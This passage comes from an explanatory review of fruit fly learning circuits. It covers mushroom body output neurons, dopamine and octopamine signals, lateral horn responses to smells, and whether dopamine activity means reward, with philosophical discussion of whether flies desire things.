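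Silencing output neurons affected memories of shock and sugar differently. Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues tested 23 lines with a strong silencing protein, then retested those that showed an effect with a weaker one. With the weaker protein, only the line that covers MVP2 had a significantly worse memory of shock after two hours, while eight lines had a worse memory of sugar. The flies still avoided shocks and went to sugar, so an inability to sense them doesn't explain the worse memory. But the block lasted through training, the wait and the test, so we can't tell from these results whether the neurons are needed to form a memory or to use it. The researchers also set strict criteria and expected to miss some neurons that matter.

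### Routes to movement

To affect how a fly walks, learned signals have to reach the neurons that control walking. Li and colleagues found the first direct connections from mushroom body output neurons to descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. Four of the "atypical" output neurons connect strongly to one descending neuron, which drives another, DNa02. Differences in activity between the left and right DNa02 are linked to steering. The output neurons on this route receive visual, temperature and humidity signals mostly from their own side of the head, so they could carry information about direction as well as value.

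Most routes are less direct, and many converge. About 1,550 neurons receive strong input from at least one type of output neuron, and nearly 40% of these receive it from two or more. The team calculated that if the outputs connected at random, they would reach about 3,200 neurons, and only 14% of those would receive input from more than one type. *Transsynaptic mapping of Drosophila mushroom body output neurons*, which used a genetic tracing method, also found excitatory and inhibitory output neurons connecting to the same cells in two downstream regions, the fan-shaped body and the lateral accessory lobe.

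The UpWind Neurons, which steer a trained fly into the wind, are another such meeting point. Only some reward compartments produce this upwind turning, so the same preference score in the maze can reflect different learned behaviors. Learned preferences should therefore not all be treated as the same signal for "good".

### Feedback to the dopamine neurons

Output neurons also connect back to dopamine neurons. Li and colleagues found direct connections of this kind from 19 of the 20 typical types of output neuron and 12 of the 14 atypical types. All five of the PPL1 neurons in this analysis, and 99 of the 150 PAM neurons, receive such input. Some of the connections return to the compartment that the output came from, and others go to different compartments, so what a fly learns in one compartment could affect what it learns in another.

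This arrangement could make learning depend on what the fly has already learned. Once an output neuron responds less to octanol, its input to the dopamine neurons changes too, so the next drop of sugar may have a different effect from the first. Several computer models of the mushroom body rely on this possibility.

At least one of these loops affects memory in living flies. Ichinose, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Reward signal in a recurrent circuit drives appetitive long-term memory formation*, studied the α1 compartment, where the output neurons and the PAM neurons connect to each other. Flies needed both kinds of neuron to acquire a long-term memory of sugar and to consolidate it after training. The feedback here appears to prolong the reward signal rather than cancel it once the fly expects the sugar. In another compartment, γ5, Li and colleagues cite evidence that feedback from an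 output neuron excites PAM neurons and helps flies unlearn their avoidance of an odour when the shocks stop. So the feedback probably has more than one function.

Later maps also show this feedback, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one fly. In *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic*, Lazar and Zhou (2026) review fifteen years of wiring data on the smell system, including a complete female brain and the male nervous system. They describe a thin forward path from the antenna surrounded by much heavier feedback. In the mushroom body, this feedback includes connections from output neurons to dopamine neurons and two giant neurons that link compartments.

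They also argue that a wiring diagram alone can't show what a circuit computes, and two facts support this. Glutamate, which many output neurons release, can excite or inhibit a cell depending on the cell's receptors. The size of the network also depends on what counts as a connection. A typical dopamine neuron has 31 input neurons if Li and colleagues require at least five synapses (contact points) per connection, but only six if they require ten.

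Still, when the dopamine neurons of two compartments receive similar inputs, the output neurons of those compartments tend to have similar targets. A given kind of teaching signal therefore tends to reach the connections that control the relevant behaviour. Learning systems in general have to direct teaching signals to the right connections, a problem known as credit assignment, and the fly's anatomy seems to solve part of it in advance.

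### Sugar, or just something good?

The switching experiments are strong evidence that dopamine signals are enough to produce learned preferences, and that flies often need these signals to learn them. They leave it unclear what, if anything, the fly's memory is about. A fly with 40 active PAM neurons comes to prefer an odour, as it would if it had eaten sugar. Its brain might now link the odour to sugar, to food, or only to something good, and its choice between two odours would look the same in each case.

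Some evidence suggests that dopamine neurons signal more than whether something is good. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* (Das, Lin and Waddell, 2016) reviews findings that different dopamine neurons respond to sugar's sweetness and to its nutritional value. Arabinose, which is sweet but not nutritious to flies, gives them only a short-term memory. Mixing it with sorbitol, which is nutritious but tasteless to them, gives them a long-term one. Blocking the nutrient-value neurons while flies learn about sucrose impairs only long-term memory. Activating those neurons while flies smell an odour can create a long-term memory of it, while activating the sweetness neurons creates only a short-term one. Learning about water requires different dopamine neurons from those for nutritious sugar, but by 2016 nobody had distinguished them from the sweetness neurons.

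Li and colleagues sorted the dopamine neurons into 40 possible groups by their inputs, and suggested that these differences could in principle support more than a dozen kinds of learning. But the groups that researchers have studied overlap in what they respond to. According to *The Neural Correlations of Olfactory Associative Reward Memories in Drosophila*, water, sucrose and alcohol all activate PAM neurons that reach a shared set of compartments.

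Das and colleagues report that hungry flies preferentially follow an odour they learned to associate with sugar, and thirsty flies one they learned to associate with water. A single store of "good" smells couldn't produce this difference, so the fly must somehow keep the two memories separate.

A fly could keep sugar and water apart without representing either. Suppose sugar changes connections in one compartment and water changes them in another, and hunger lets the first compartment affect walking while thirst lets the second. The fly will follow the right smell for its needs, but its brain will link the first compartment to sugar only in that sugar changed it. Philosophers who explain content by function, as Papineau and Millikan do, might say this is enough, since the arrangement exists because it gets hungry flies to sugar. Those who think the fly must expect sugar in particular will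 want evidence that the odour brings back something specific to sugar, and none of the experiments that switch neurons on tested for this.

Dopamine neurons can also change how strongly a reward affects learning, even when the reward itself stays the same. In *Presynaptic inhibition of dopamine neurons controls optimistic bias*, Yamagata, Ezaki and colleagues (2021) reduced the level of a receptor that normally inhibits PAM neurons. Sugar then produced larger responses in these neurons, and with repeated training the flies' memory levelled off at a higher score, though they learned no faster. Learning theory predicts this pattern for a larger reward. The flies' memory was also less specific, so they followed mixtures containing less of the trained odour.

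The case for a general signal is stronger for punishment. To learn from electric shock and high heat, flies also need the dopamine neurons that respond to bitter tastes. Das and colleagues conclude that these neurons may signal how bad something is but not what kind of bad thing it is. If so, a fly that has learned to avoid octanol may have nothing in its mushroom body that indicates whether the odor was paired with a shock, heat or a bitter taste.

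## Unlearned and learned responses to smells

A hungry fly will walk towards vinegar without any training. Experiments since about 2013 have found that the mushroom body and the lateral horn, the other brain region that receives smell signals, both take part in unlearned responses to smells as well as learned ones. The textbook division, in which the lateral horn handles unlearned responses and the mushroom body handles learned ones, is therefore not strict, and it doesn't justify assigning instinct to one circuit and desire, if flies have it, to the other.

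### Two routes from the antennal lobe

The same projection neurons supply the mushroom body and the lateral horn, but they connect differently in each. *Neurogenetic dissection of the Drosophila lateral horn reveals major outputs* (Dolan, Frechter and colleagues, 2019) describes their connections to the mushroom body's Kenyon cells as random, though this is disputed. In the lateral horn, corresponding projection neurons connect to the same kinds of cell in different flies. The lateral horn also has far more kinds of cell, about 500 compared with 15 types of Kenyon cell, according to *Behavioral algorithms and neural mechanisms underlying odor-modulated locomotion in insects*.

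Fixed wiring suits responses that have been useful for many generations. Fermenting fruit smells of vinegar, so flies that approach vinegar tend to find food. Natural selection can favour a connection from the glomeruli that detect vinegar to neurons that promote approach, but only if the connection develops in much the same way in every fly. It cannot favour a particular connection from Kenyon cells if the cells that respond to vinegar differ from one fly to the next.

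Random wiring lets a fly learn about smells that none of its ancestors ever encountered, because even a new smell activates its own set of Kenyon cells. A fixed circuit could do this only if it had evolved a separate adjustable pathway for each smell.

For a long time, the evidence that the lateral horn produces unlearned responses to smells was indirect. Researchers silenced the mushroom body and saw that these responses survived. Varela, Gaspar and colleagues (2019) tested the lateral horn's role directly in *Avoidance response to CO2 in the lateral horn*, and found that flies need two sets of lateral horn neurons for their full response to carbon dioxide, which they avoid without training. Tests with other smells indicated that these neurons are specific to carbon dioxide.

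Dolan, Frechter and colleagues also switched on lateral horn neurons with light, as others had done with the mushroom body's output neurons. They tested 89 genetic lines covering 50 cell types. Three lines made flies approach the light, and twelve made them avoid it or lose some of their usual attraction to it. Other cells had more specific effects on movement, with one type making flies walk faster and another making tethered flies turn more in flight. So the lateral horn seems to do more than label smells as good or bad.

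### Remembering a shock through the lateral horn

Pairing an odour with shock weakens the response of several output neurons to the odour. One of them, MBON-α2sc, sends its fibre into the lateral horn, and flies need it to recall that an odour came with a shock. To find the cells that receive its signal there, Dolan, Belliart-Guérin and colleagues (2018), in *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers Is Required for Memory*, searched images of about 3,500 genetic lines for neurons that overlap with its endings. They selected two closely related types, PD2a1 and PD2b1. Electron microscopy showed seven of these neurons on one side of a fly's brain, all with direct input from MBON-α2sc.

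The team then trained flies with shocks and warmed them before the test to silence the PD2 neurons. Three hours after training, these flies remembered the odour paired with shock less well than controls. A day after five spaced rounds of training, they showed no memory of it. Untrained flies dislike octanol and methylcyclohexanol at the strengths used, and flies with silenced PD2 neurons still avoided both smells as much as controls did when the alternative was odourless air. Flies therefore needed these lateral horn neurons for learned avoidance of the two smells but not for unlearned avoidance.

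In untrained flies, the PD2 neurons help produce attraction. Most of their direct smell input comes from glomeruli that respond to food odours. Silencing them in starved flies eliminated attraction to cider vinegar. It also reduced attraction to ethyl acetate, a fruity-smelling chemical, but not to the similar isoamyl acetate.

The researchers propose that octanol normally excites the PD2 neurons, partly through MBON-α2sc, which makes the fly slightly more likely to approach, and that shock training weakens this effect. This could explain how the same cells serve both attraction and learned avoidance. In the maze, the fly chooses between two smells it dislikes about equally, so a small loss of attraction to one could be enough to send it into the other arm. Recordings support part of the proposal, since the PD2 neurons responded less to the trained odour both three hours and a day after training.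 If the proposal is right, some learned avoidance is a reduction in inherited attraction.

In the 2019 experiments, however, switching on the PD2 neurons had no consistent effect on whether walking flies approached the light, although it did make tethered flies beat their wings more powerfully. These neurons may be necessary for attraction but not sufficient to produce it.

The mushroom body's influence on the PD2 neurons also depends on the smell. Silencing MBON-α2sc reduced the neurons' response to octanol, methylcyclohexanol and both fruity chemicals, but not to vinegar. The 2018 paper suggests that evolution may have made attraction to vinegar hard to reverse because vinegar is a reliable sign of food. Its experiments didn't test whether punishment can reverse this attraction.

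### Carbon dioxide, vinegar and hunger

The mushroom body also takes part in responses that need no training. Flies avoid carbon dioxide even though the rotting fruit they feed on gives it off. In *Neural circuits underlying CO2 behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, Bräcker (2014) offered flies a choice between plain air and a mixture of carbon dioxide and vinegar. Fed flies avoided the mixture as strongly as they avoided carbon dioxide alone, but many flies that had gone 42 hours without food chose the mixture.

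Hungry flies avoided carbon dioxide alone as much as fed flies did, so hunger hadn't simply dulled their response to the gas. When Bräcker replaced the carbon dioxide with octanol, hungry flies still avoided the mixture with vinegar, so vinegar didn't make them accept just any unpleasant smell.

The silencing experiments suggest that hungry flies do not need the mushroom body to override their avoidance. With all their Kenyon cells blocked, hungry flies still overcame their aversion to the mixture, and fed flies behaved like hungry ones. When carbon dioxide was presented alone, the block made no difference to fed flies or to flies starved for 12 hours, but it weakened avoidance in flies starved for 24 hours or more.

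The simplest interpretation is that the mushroom body carries a signal to avoid carbon dioxide, and that flies need this signal only when they are very hungry or when vinegar is present. At other times, the route through the lateral horn is presumably enough for avoidance.

Lewis, Siju and colleagues (2015), in *A Higher Brain Circuit for Immediate Integration of Conflicting Sensory Information*, found a way that vinegar can weaken that signal. Some output neurons in β′2, a part of the mushroom body, respond to carbon dioxide and promote avoidance. PAM dopamine neurons that reach the same area respond to food odour, and activating them reduces the avoidance. Lewis's thesis, *A neural circuit for resolving sensory conflict in drosophila* (2016), adds that the output neurons respond less to carbon dioxide when vinegar is present. This fits Bräcker's results, since blocking the Kenyon cells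 would remove the same signal that vinegar weakens.

Vinegar has little effect on fed flies, so hunger must act somewhere in the circuit, and dopamine may be involved there too. Bräcker and colleagues found that blocking a broad set of dopamine neurons increased avoidance of carbon dioxide only in starved flies, while activating them decreased it only in fed flies.

In these experiments, dopamine affects the fly's immediate behaviour, whether or not the fly learns anything. We therefore can't treat every response in a dopamine neuron as a teaching signal, even in the PAM cluster. *Innate and learned odor-guided behaviors utilize distinct molecular signaling pathways* reports that innate and learned responses to smells rely on different molecular signals within a shared dopamine circuit, which might be how the same neurons can both influence immediate behaviour and support learning.

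Unlearned responses are also quite flexible. According to *Flies Avoid Current Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, carbon dioxide can attract flies in flight, through different receptors from those that drive avoidance. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes an experiment in which free-flying flies preferred vinegar mixed with carbon dioxide to vinegar alone. A fly's inherited response to a smell can therefore vary with hunger, activity and whatever else is in the air.

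### Where inherited and learned signals meet

Learning can reverse an inherited attraction. Fruit fly larvae crawl towards ethyl acetate without training. In *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain*, Eschbach, Fushiki and colleagues (2021) exposed groups of about 30 larvae to this smell while using light to activate neurons that normally respond to painful stimuli. For other groups, they presented the smell and activated these neurons at separate times. They then measured each group's net progress towards the smell as a fraction of the distance crawled.

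Larvae that had received the smell and the punishment separately scored about +0.1, meaning that they got one centimetre closer to the smell for every ten centimetres they crawled. Those that had received them together scored about −0.1, so they were now moving away. Larvae steer by turning more often when they are heading the wrong way. Before punishment, they turned more often when the smell got weaker, but after the smell was paired with punishment, they did so when it got stronger.

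Researchers traced all the neurons that receive direct input from the larva's mushroom body output neurons, and found several types that also receive input from the lateral horn. Some of these "convergence neurons" are excited by lateral horn cells that respond to attractive smells and by output neurons that promote approach, and are inhibited by output neurons that promote avoidance. When these convergence neurons are active, the larva turns less, so it keeps going towards the smell.

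Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ethyl acetate gives such a neuron +3 from the lateral horn, +4 from the approach-promoting outputs and −4 from the avoidance-promoting ones. The total is +3, and the larva approaches. If punishment cuts the approach-promoting input to zero, the total becomes −1, although the inherited +3 is unchanged. Eschbach and colleagues confirmed the inputs and the effect on turning for two of these neurons, but they only speculate that learning reverses behaviour by shifting this balance.

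Learned and unlearned signals also meet in adult flies. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* proposed that they converge just outside the mushroom body. Dolan, Frechter and colleagues later estimated, from the overlap between neurons in microscope images, that about 30% of the lateral horn's output types interact with mushroom body neurons. The other 70% showed no significant overlap, so much of the textbook division may still hold.

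Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences*, used two wiring maps of the adult fly brain to examine the superior protocerebrum, a region between the lateral horn and the mushroom body. They found about 1,400 neurons on each side that make at least 85% of their connections within this region. The region receives input mainly through those two areas and sends many of its outputs to the central complex, which helps the fly choose where to go. Attractive signals, inherited or learned, tend to reach these neurons through excitatory connections, and aversive signals through inhibitory ones. This arrangement would let the neurons add the signals up, though a wiring map can't show that they do.

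### The immediate appeal of sweetness

Sweet taste has a positive valence that flies don't need to learn. When sugar touches its taste organs, a hungry fly extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and starts to eat. The experiments by Liu, Plaçais and colleagues showed that this kind of reflex doesn't depend on the PAM neurons that flies need to learn from sugar.

The mushroom body can still influence whether a fly accepts sugar. Flies extend the proboscis less readily after experimenters have paired sugar with something unpleasant. Chia and Scott (2020), in *Activation of specific mushroom body output neurons inhibits proboscis extension*, found that activating certain output neurons also reduced proboscis extension to sugar and made flies consume less sucrose. Together, these results suggest that the immediate appeal of sweetness arises mostly outside the mushroom body, which can reduce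 it.

### Two flies and one smell

Imagine two hungry flies walking along the same path towards a drop of ethyl acetate. The first has never had any training and inherited its attraction. The second comes from a strain whose PD2 neurons don't work, so the smell had little appeal for it until yesterday, when it came with sugar. (This second fly is imaginary but plausible, since flies don't need MBON-α2sc to recall memories of reward.)

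On the simple action-based theory, both flies desire to reach the smell, because both are disposed to go there. On the belief-involving version, walking to the smell doesn't show that either fly desires anything, because neither has shown that it will take a new action once it learns where that action leads. Carruthers would not count either walk as evidence of a mind, because the untrained fly's could be an innate routine and the trained fly's could be a conditioned habit.

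On the pleasure-based and good-based theories, whether a fly desires a smell doesn't depend on where its attraction came from. Trained or untrained, the fly might enjoy the smell, or the smell might appear good to it, and we can't tell from its walking. On the functionalist and interpretationist theories, too, either both flies desire the smell or neither does, if the rest of their behaviour is alike.

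On a function-based theory, both flies' attraction to the smell has the purpose of getting food. The untrained fly is attracted because approaching such smells led its ancestors to food, while the trained fly is attracted because its ancestors benefited from being able to learn and because it found sugar itself. Papineau accepts both kinds of history as sources of purpose. But having this purpose doesn't make either state a desire, since each may only be one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

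Neither fly has passed the test for goal-directed behavior, but the test is easier to apply to the trained fly. Researchers could make sugar less attractive and see whether the trained fly still follows the smell. The untrained fly has never learned that the smell leads to anything, so there is no learned outcome to devalue. If it lost interest in the smell after a meal, this would show that its attraction depends on hunger, but not that it knew what following the smell would lead to.

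The reward-based theory concerns what can drive learning in an animal now, and sugar can do that in both flies. If their brains represent sugar in the right way, both desire sugar, even before they start walking. But reward learning produced only the trained fly's attraction, and the desire for sugar helps to explain only that fly's walk.

On the reward-based theory, the untrained fly desires the smell itself if a representation of the smell can drive reward learning. This is possible, because Dolan, Frechter and colleagues found that many lateral horn outputs end close to the receiving branches of dopamine neurons. One could test this by pairing the smell with a coloured light, without food. If the fly later preferred that colour, the smell would be acting as a reward.

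Two flies could make the same walk even if desire moved only one of them. Similarly, one person might walk to the kitchen because they want a snack and another because they are sleepwalking, and we couldn't tell which was which from their paths. So the different explanations of the flies' walks are not a good reason to doubt the reward-based theory.

A third imagined fly is more of a problem for the reward-based theory. It is untrained and can no longer learn from any reward, but it still follows food smells when it is hungry, eats the sugar it finds and stops when it is full. The theory implies that this fly has no desire for food. A defender can reply that the fly has only inherited routines that hunger switches on and off. The carbon dioxide experiments weaken this reply a little, because they show flies using inherited responses to balance hunger, the smell of food and an unpleasant gas,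 which is more than we usually expect of a routine. But a fly could balance these signals without representing food as something to obtain, so the case counts against the theory mainly for those who already think that seeking and eating food when hungry is enough for wanting it.

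## What dopamine neurons respond to besides reward and punishment

The dopamine neurons that reach the mushroom body are active even without sugar or shock, and their activity changes when the fly walks, smells something new or gets hungry. Other dopamine neurons, which don't reach the mushroom body, help keep the fly awake or slow its heart under threat. So a burst of dopamine in a fly's brain isn't enough to show that the fly has received a reward.

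Most of this evidence comes from calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and film the glow through a microscope. The method can follow many neurons at once in a living fly, but the glow can outlast the firing by seconds, which blurs separate bursts together. It is also poor at revealing when a neuron fires less than usual. The voltage recordings in *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* pick up individual spikes, and they show that PPL1 neurons can increase or decrease their firing in response to punishments, rewards and odours. Imaging also can't show what the activity does, so researchers still have to switch neurons on or off to find out.

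### Walking and tracking a smell

In *Coordinated and Compartmentalized Neuromodulation Shapes Sensory Processing in Drosophila*, Cohn, Morantte and Ruta (2015) filmed about 40 dopamine neurons that reach the γ lobe of the mushroom body. According to *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons*, a review of this and related work, activity rose in the γ2 and γ3 compartments and fell in γ4 and γ5 while the fly walked. These neurons also respond to sugar or shock, so a single cell's activity can depend both on what the fly is doing and on what has just happened to it. Cohn and colleagues compare the mushroom body to a switchboard, in which dopamine routes the same odour signal to different outputs depending on the fly's state and experience.

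Siju, Štih and colleagues (2020), in *Valence and State-Dependent Population Coding in Dopaminergic Neurons*, also found activity that changed with walking, in flies on a ball with no odour present. But γ4 and γ5 became more active during walking, not less. The two teams used different imaging methods, and it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

Dopamine activity may also depend on why a fly is walking. In *Context-dependent representations of movement in Drosophila dopaminergic reinforcement pathways*, Zolin, Cohn and colleagues (2021) recorded from dopamine neurons in the mushroom body while flies walked on a treadmill-like ball in a stream of air that carried odours. According to *Dopamine's many roles, explained*, an account of the study from the laboratory's own institution, Rockefeller University, dopamine activity closely followed the fly's movements when it was tracking an attractive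 smell such as cider vinegar, but not when it was just wandering about. If the activity simply reflected leg movements, it should have followed them during both kinds of walking.

The team then found that suppressing the neurons weakened tracking even in starving flies, while activating them made fully fed flies, which normally ignore food smells, pursue the odour. Dopamine therefore helps to drive the behaviour as it happens, as in the experiments with carbon dioxide and vinegar.

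Vanessa Ruta, who led the work, suggests that flies may evaluate their behaviour at every step, with dopamine making them more likely to continue an action that is going well. On this interpretation, the activity during tracking is still a kind of reward signal, but for making progress rather than tasting sugar. The activity might instead reflect how motivated the fly is. The two are hard to tell apart because a more motivated fly also makes more progress. They could be separated by letting the fly run hard after an odour while the apparatus stops it from getting any closer. A signal for progress should then fall, while a signal for motivation could stay high.

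Sayin and colleagues (2019) found that hungry flies on a treadmill kept tracking a food odour that never led to food, and increased their effort over repeated trials. This persistence depended on mushroom body output neurons and dopamine signalling. A learner that only updated the odour's value would be expected to stop tracking it as the failures added up. Hunger seems to outweigh those failures, at least for a while.

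Dopamine can also change a fly's response to an odour presented alone. *Dopaminergic neurons dynamically update sensory values during olfactory maneuver* (2023) reports that an odour by itself can alter the activity of output neurons, and that this change depends on dopamine and on the odour's current value. Switching particular dopamine neurons on or off changed how flies steered in a virtual odour environment. Connections in the mushroom body may therefore change slightly all the time, not only during training.

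### New smells

In the α′3 compartment, dopamine seems to help flies learn which smells are familiar. A new odour strongly activates the compartment's output neurons, and the fly becomes alert. The neurons' response fades quickly when the odour is repeated, but only if the odour can activate the dopamine neuron that reaches α′3. Silencing the output neurons abolishes the alerting response, and activating them artificially triggers it without a new smell.

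The mechanism looks much like the one behind learning from sugar or shock, but the fly has received nothing good or bad. It has learned that it has met the smell before. The dopamine is a teaching signal in that it changes connections and later behaviour, but there is no reason to call it a reward or a punishment.

Something similar may happen outside the mushroom body. The fly has an internal compass that tracks the direction it is facing, and some of the dopamine neurons that reach this compass are active when the fly turns. A fly can learn the most about how its surroundings look from different angles while turning, so this dopamine may help determine when the compass learns, again without any reward.

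### Many signals across the compartments

Siju and colleagues recorded dopamine activity from all 15 compartments in 201 female flies. Each fly smelled two of 12 odours, with no sugar or shock. They then used a statistical method to guess, from the dopamine activity alone, what a fly was smelling and what state it was in.

| What the method had to guess | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
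| Whether the odour was one that flies naturally like or dislike | 70% | 49% |
| Which of the 12 odours it was | 29% | 8% |
| Whether the fly was fed or starved | 65% | 57% |

The test of liked and disliked odours used vinegar and yeast, which attract flies, and citronella, geosmin and peppermint, which repel them. The disliked odours produced stronger responses in α3, α′1 and γ2, and the liked ones in β2, β′2 and γ4. This division roughly matches the one between PPL1 and PAM neurons. Sugar and bitter quinine produced a similar pattern, although γ4 stood out for liked odours and γ5 for sugar. So there seems to be something like a general signal for good and bad across smell and taste, even in flies that are not being trained.

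But it is mixed with other information. Hunger affected the responses to odours, most clearly in α1, β1, β′2 and γ4, though no single compartment's response was enough to identify a hungry fly. Dopamine neurons in mated and virgin females responded differently to a male pheromone, particularly in α3 and β′1. Walking, measured in a separate set of flies, had about as large an effect as hunger.

These results show that the information is present, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. Hunger also had a small effect, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the recordings, compared with about 23% for differences between compartments. All the factors the team could identify, including the order of the odours, together accounted for only 36%. Some of the rest may come from differences between individual flies, differences in how brightly the neurons glowed, or the flies' attempts to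 move while their legs were held still for the odour recordings.

There is independent evidence that hunger affects these neurons. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes work in which several hunger and satiety signals, including insulin, acted on dopamine neurons in the mushroom body. Hunger probably acts through these neurons to adjust the output neurons that promote the search for food. In hungry flies, dopamine also acts outside the mushroom body, strengthening the signals that sugar-sensing neurons send to the brain.

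### Forgetting and sleep

In 2012, Berry and colleagues showed that dopamine also makes flies forget. They trained flies to associate an odour with punishment or reward. For both kinds of memory, blocking a small set of dopamine neurons after training slowed forgetting, and stimulating them sped it up.

Two of the dopamine neurons involved in forgetting reach the mushroom body and are active even when no training is going on. One of them, PPL1-γ1pedc, can replace an electric shock during training, yet extra activity in it after training makes a fly forget a punishment. This suggests that its activity doesn't always signal punishment. Berry and colleagues found that Kenyon cells use one dopamine receptor for learning and a different one for forgetting, which helps to explain how dopamine can do both.

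The other neuron reaches γ2 and the neighbouring α′1 compartment, and its activity rises when the fly walks. The same laboratory later found that sleep reduces this kind of activity and protects memories from it. An active fly may therefore forget faster than a resting one, even when the memory is still accurate.

Sleep depends partly on dopamine. Dopamine neurons that reach the fan-shaped body, a region outside the mushroom body, help keep flies awake. *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* describes the mushroom body as critical for regulating sleep too. Dopamine is also involved in more sudden kinds of arousal. In *Neural Control of Startle-Induced Locomotion by the Mushroom Bodies and Associated Neurons*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2018) gently jolted flies in a narrow column, which makes them climb rapidly. Some of the dopamine neurons that reach the mushroom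 body affected how well the flies climbed.

### Four neurons that slow the heart

The clearest example of dopamine playing a role other than reward comes from outside the mushroom body. In *Dopaminergic neurons linking threat processing to cardiac modulation and locomotor responses*, Tsuji, Jinkoma and colleagues (2026) studied how flies respond to a puff of air. They fixed the fly above a ball, filmed its heart through its back with infrared light, and filmed its legs from the side. A half-second puff briefly slowed the heart and made the fly walk more. In another setup, ten puffs over ten seconds slowed the heart by about 10%.

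The team silenced smaller and smaller groups of dopamine neurons and traced this effect to four cells, two on each side of the brain. These DA-WED neurons project to a region called the wedge. They became more active during the puffs, and silencing them reduced the slowing of the heart. When the researchers activated them with one second of red light, the heart slowed by about 10% without any puff.

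Silencing the four neurons also made flies walk less after a puff, and activating them made flies walk more. Neither change affected grooming, which a puff normally suppresses, so the neurons don't trigger every response to a puff. The slower heart might itself make flies walk more. To test this, the team slowed the heart directly by using light to act on its muscle cells, and the flies did walk more. But control flies also walked a little more when the light came on, so the slower heart may only have strengthened a reaction to the light.

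The same four neurons also affect appetite. Flies that have gone without protein prefer yeast to sugar, and silencing the DA-WED neurons weakens this preference. Tsuji and colleagues found that the neurons affect appetite and the heart through different targets. Silencing the cells through which the neurons promote eating yeast had no effect on the heart. Flies with a defective version of one dopamine receptor had a normal appetite for protein, but their hearts did not slow normally.

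A threat activates these neurons, and they also promote eating. Their activity is hard to describe as an amount of reward or punishment, and nothing in the study suggests that they drive learning. This is good evidence against treating dopamine as a reward chemical wherever it appears in the brain, but much weaker evidence about the PAM neurons, which are different cells with different connections.

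### Octopamine in crickets

Crickets seem to use octopamine instead of dopamine as their reward signal. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets smelled an odour and then received a drop of either water or very salty water. Half an hour before training, researchers injected some crickets with a drug that blocks octopamine receptors. These crickets failed to learn normally about the water but learned normally about the salt. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors had the opposite effect. Experiments that disabled the receptor genes led to the same conclusion, so it is less likely that the drug results came from effects on something other than these receptors.

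The drugs also affected crickets after they had learned. Crickets trained with water didn't show their learned preference if they received the octopamine blocker before the test, and the dopamine blocker likewise disrupted learned avoidance of the odour paired with salt. As with dopamine in the tracking flies, a chemical needed for learning also affects the animal's immediate behaviour.

Fruit flies seem to use the two chemicals differently. Experiments by Burke and colleagues suggest that their octopamine mostly relays information about sugar's sweetness to dopamine neurons. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* also reports that some octopamine neurons make starved flies more active, while others, which reach the mushroom body, stop flies from searching further once they have found food. Neither octopamine nor dopamine signals the same thing in all insects, or even throughout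 a single fly.

### Does dopamine mean reward?

Recordings in flies show that dopamine neurons respond to movement, novelty and internal state as well as to reward and punishment, and that different neurons respond differently. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, 2021) points out that these recordings don't fit the simplest models of reinforcement learning, in which the teaching signal is a single number sent to every connection that can learn.

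A critic could deny that the neurons carry a reward signal at all. Suppose that the dopamine level in γ4 is normally 5, that sugar raises it by 3, and that walking lowers it by 3. These numbers are made up, but the directions of the effects match the findings of Cohn and colleagues. A walking fly that tastes sugar then has a level of 5, the same as a fly standing still and tasting nothing. The connections in γ4 are exposed only to the dopamine, so they should change by the same amount in both cases. The dopamine would look like a reward signal only because experimenters gave sugar to flies that weren't walking.

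Experiments that activate dopamine neurons give the critic some further support. If a dopamine neuron signalled reward, flies should approach a place where it is activated and also learn to like a smell paired with its activation. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* (Toshima, Behrad and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of adult flies in which these two effects often failed to match. In some experiments, flies sought the activation of a set of dopamine neurons in one setup and avoided it in another.

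The usual reply is that a signal can teach an animal the value of things and also have other effects. Toshima and colleagues provide direct evidence for this in fly larvae. They used light to activate, one at a time, three types of dopamine neuron that reach the larva's mushroom body. Activating each type could create a memory of an odour, and activating some of them also made the larvae bend more and crawl more slowly while the light was on.

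The change in crawling is unlikely to explain what looked like a memory. The evidence comes from recordings of larvae with a much larger set of active dopamine neurons. Larvae that had received the odour and the activation together later avoided the odour, while those that had received them separately approached it, yet both groups bent and crawled in much the same way during the test. An individual larva's movement in the first minute also didn't predict its position in the second minute.

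These experiments also complicate the reply. When the researchers activated one type of neuron at a time, larvae didn't learn to avoid an odour presented during the activation. They only came to like an odour more if it was presented at a different time from the activation, as if it had become a sign of safety. Larvae learned to avoid the paired odour only when the researchers activated more than one type together. So even where dopamine clearly drives learning, what an animal learns may depend on a combination of neurons, and it could be a mistake to ask what any one of them signals.

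This suggests an answer to the problem of the walking fly. Sugar and standing still have the same effect on the connections in γ4, but walking raises dopamine in some compartments and lowers it in others. Since the fly's choice depends on a rough sum over many output neurons, some of the unwanted changes could cancel out. In Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's model, the combined activity of many dopamine neurons can represent a prediction error even though each neuron responds to a mixture of things. Timing also helps, because few Kenyon cells are active when no odour is present, so dopamine released then can weaken few connections.

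The reply seems right about sugar and the PAM neurons, but the evidence for it comes from experiments that switched these neurons on and off, not from the presence of dopamine. The recordings of walking and hunger don't undermine those experiments, but they do rule out inferring reward from dopamine activity alone. An observer who saw only a rise in dopamine activity in γ4 couldn't tell whether the fly had tasted sugar, smelled vinegar or changed how it was moving.

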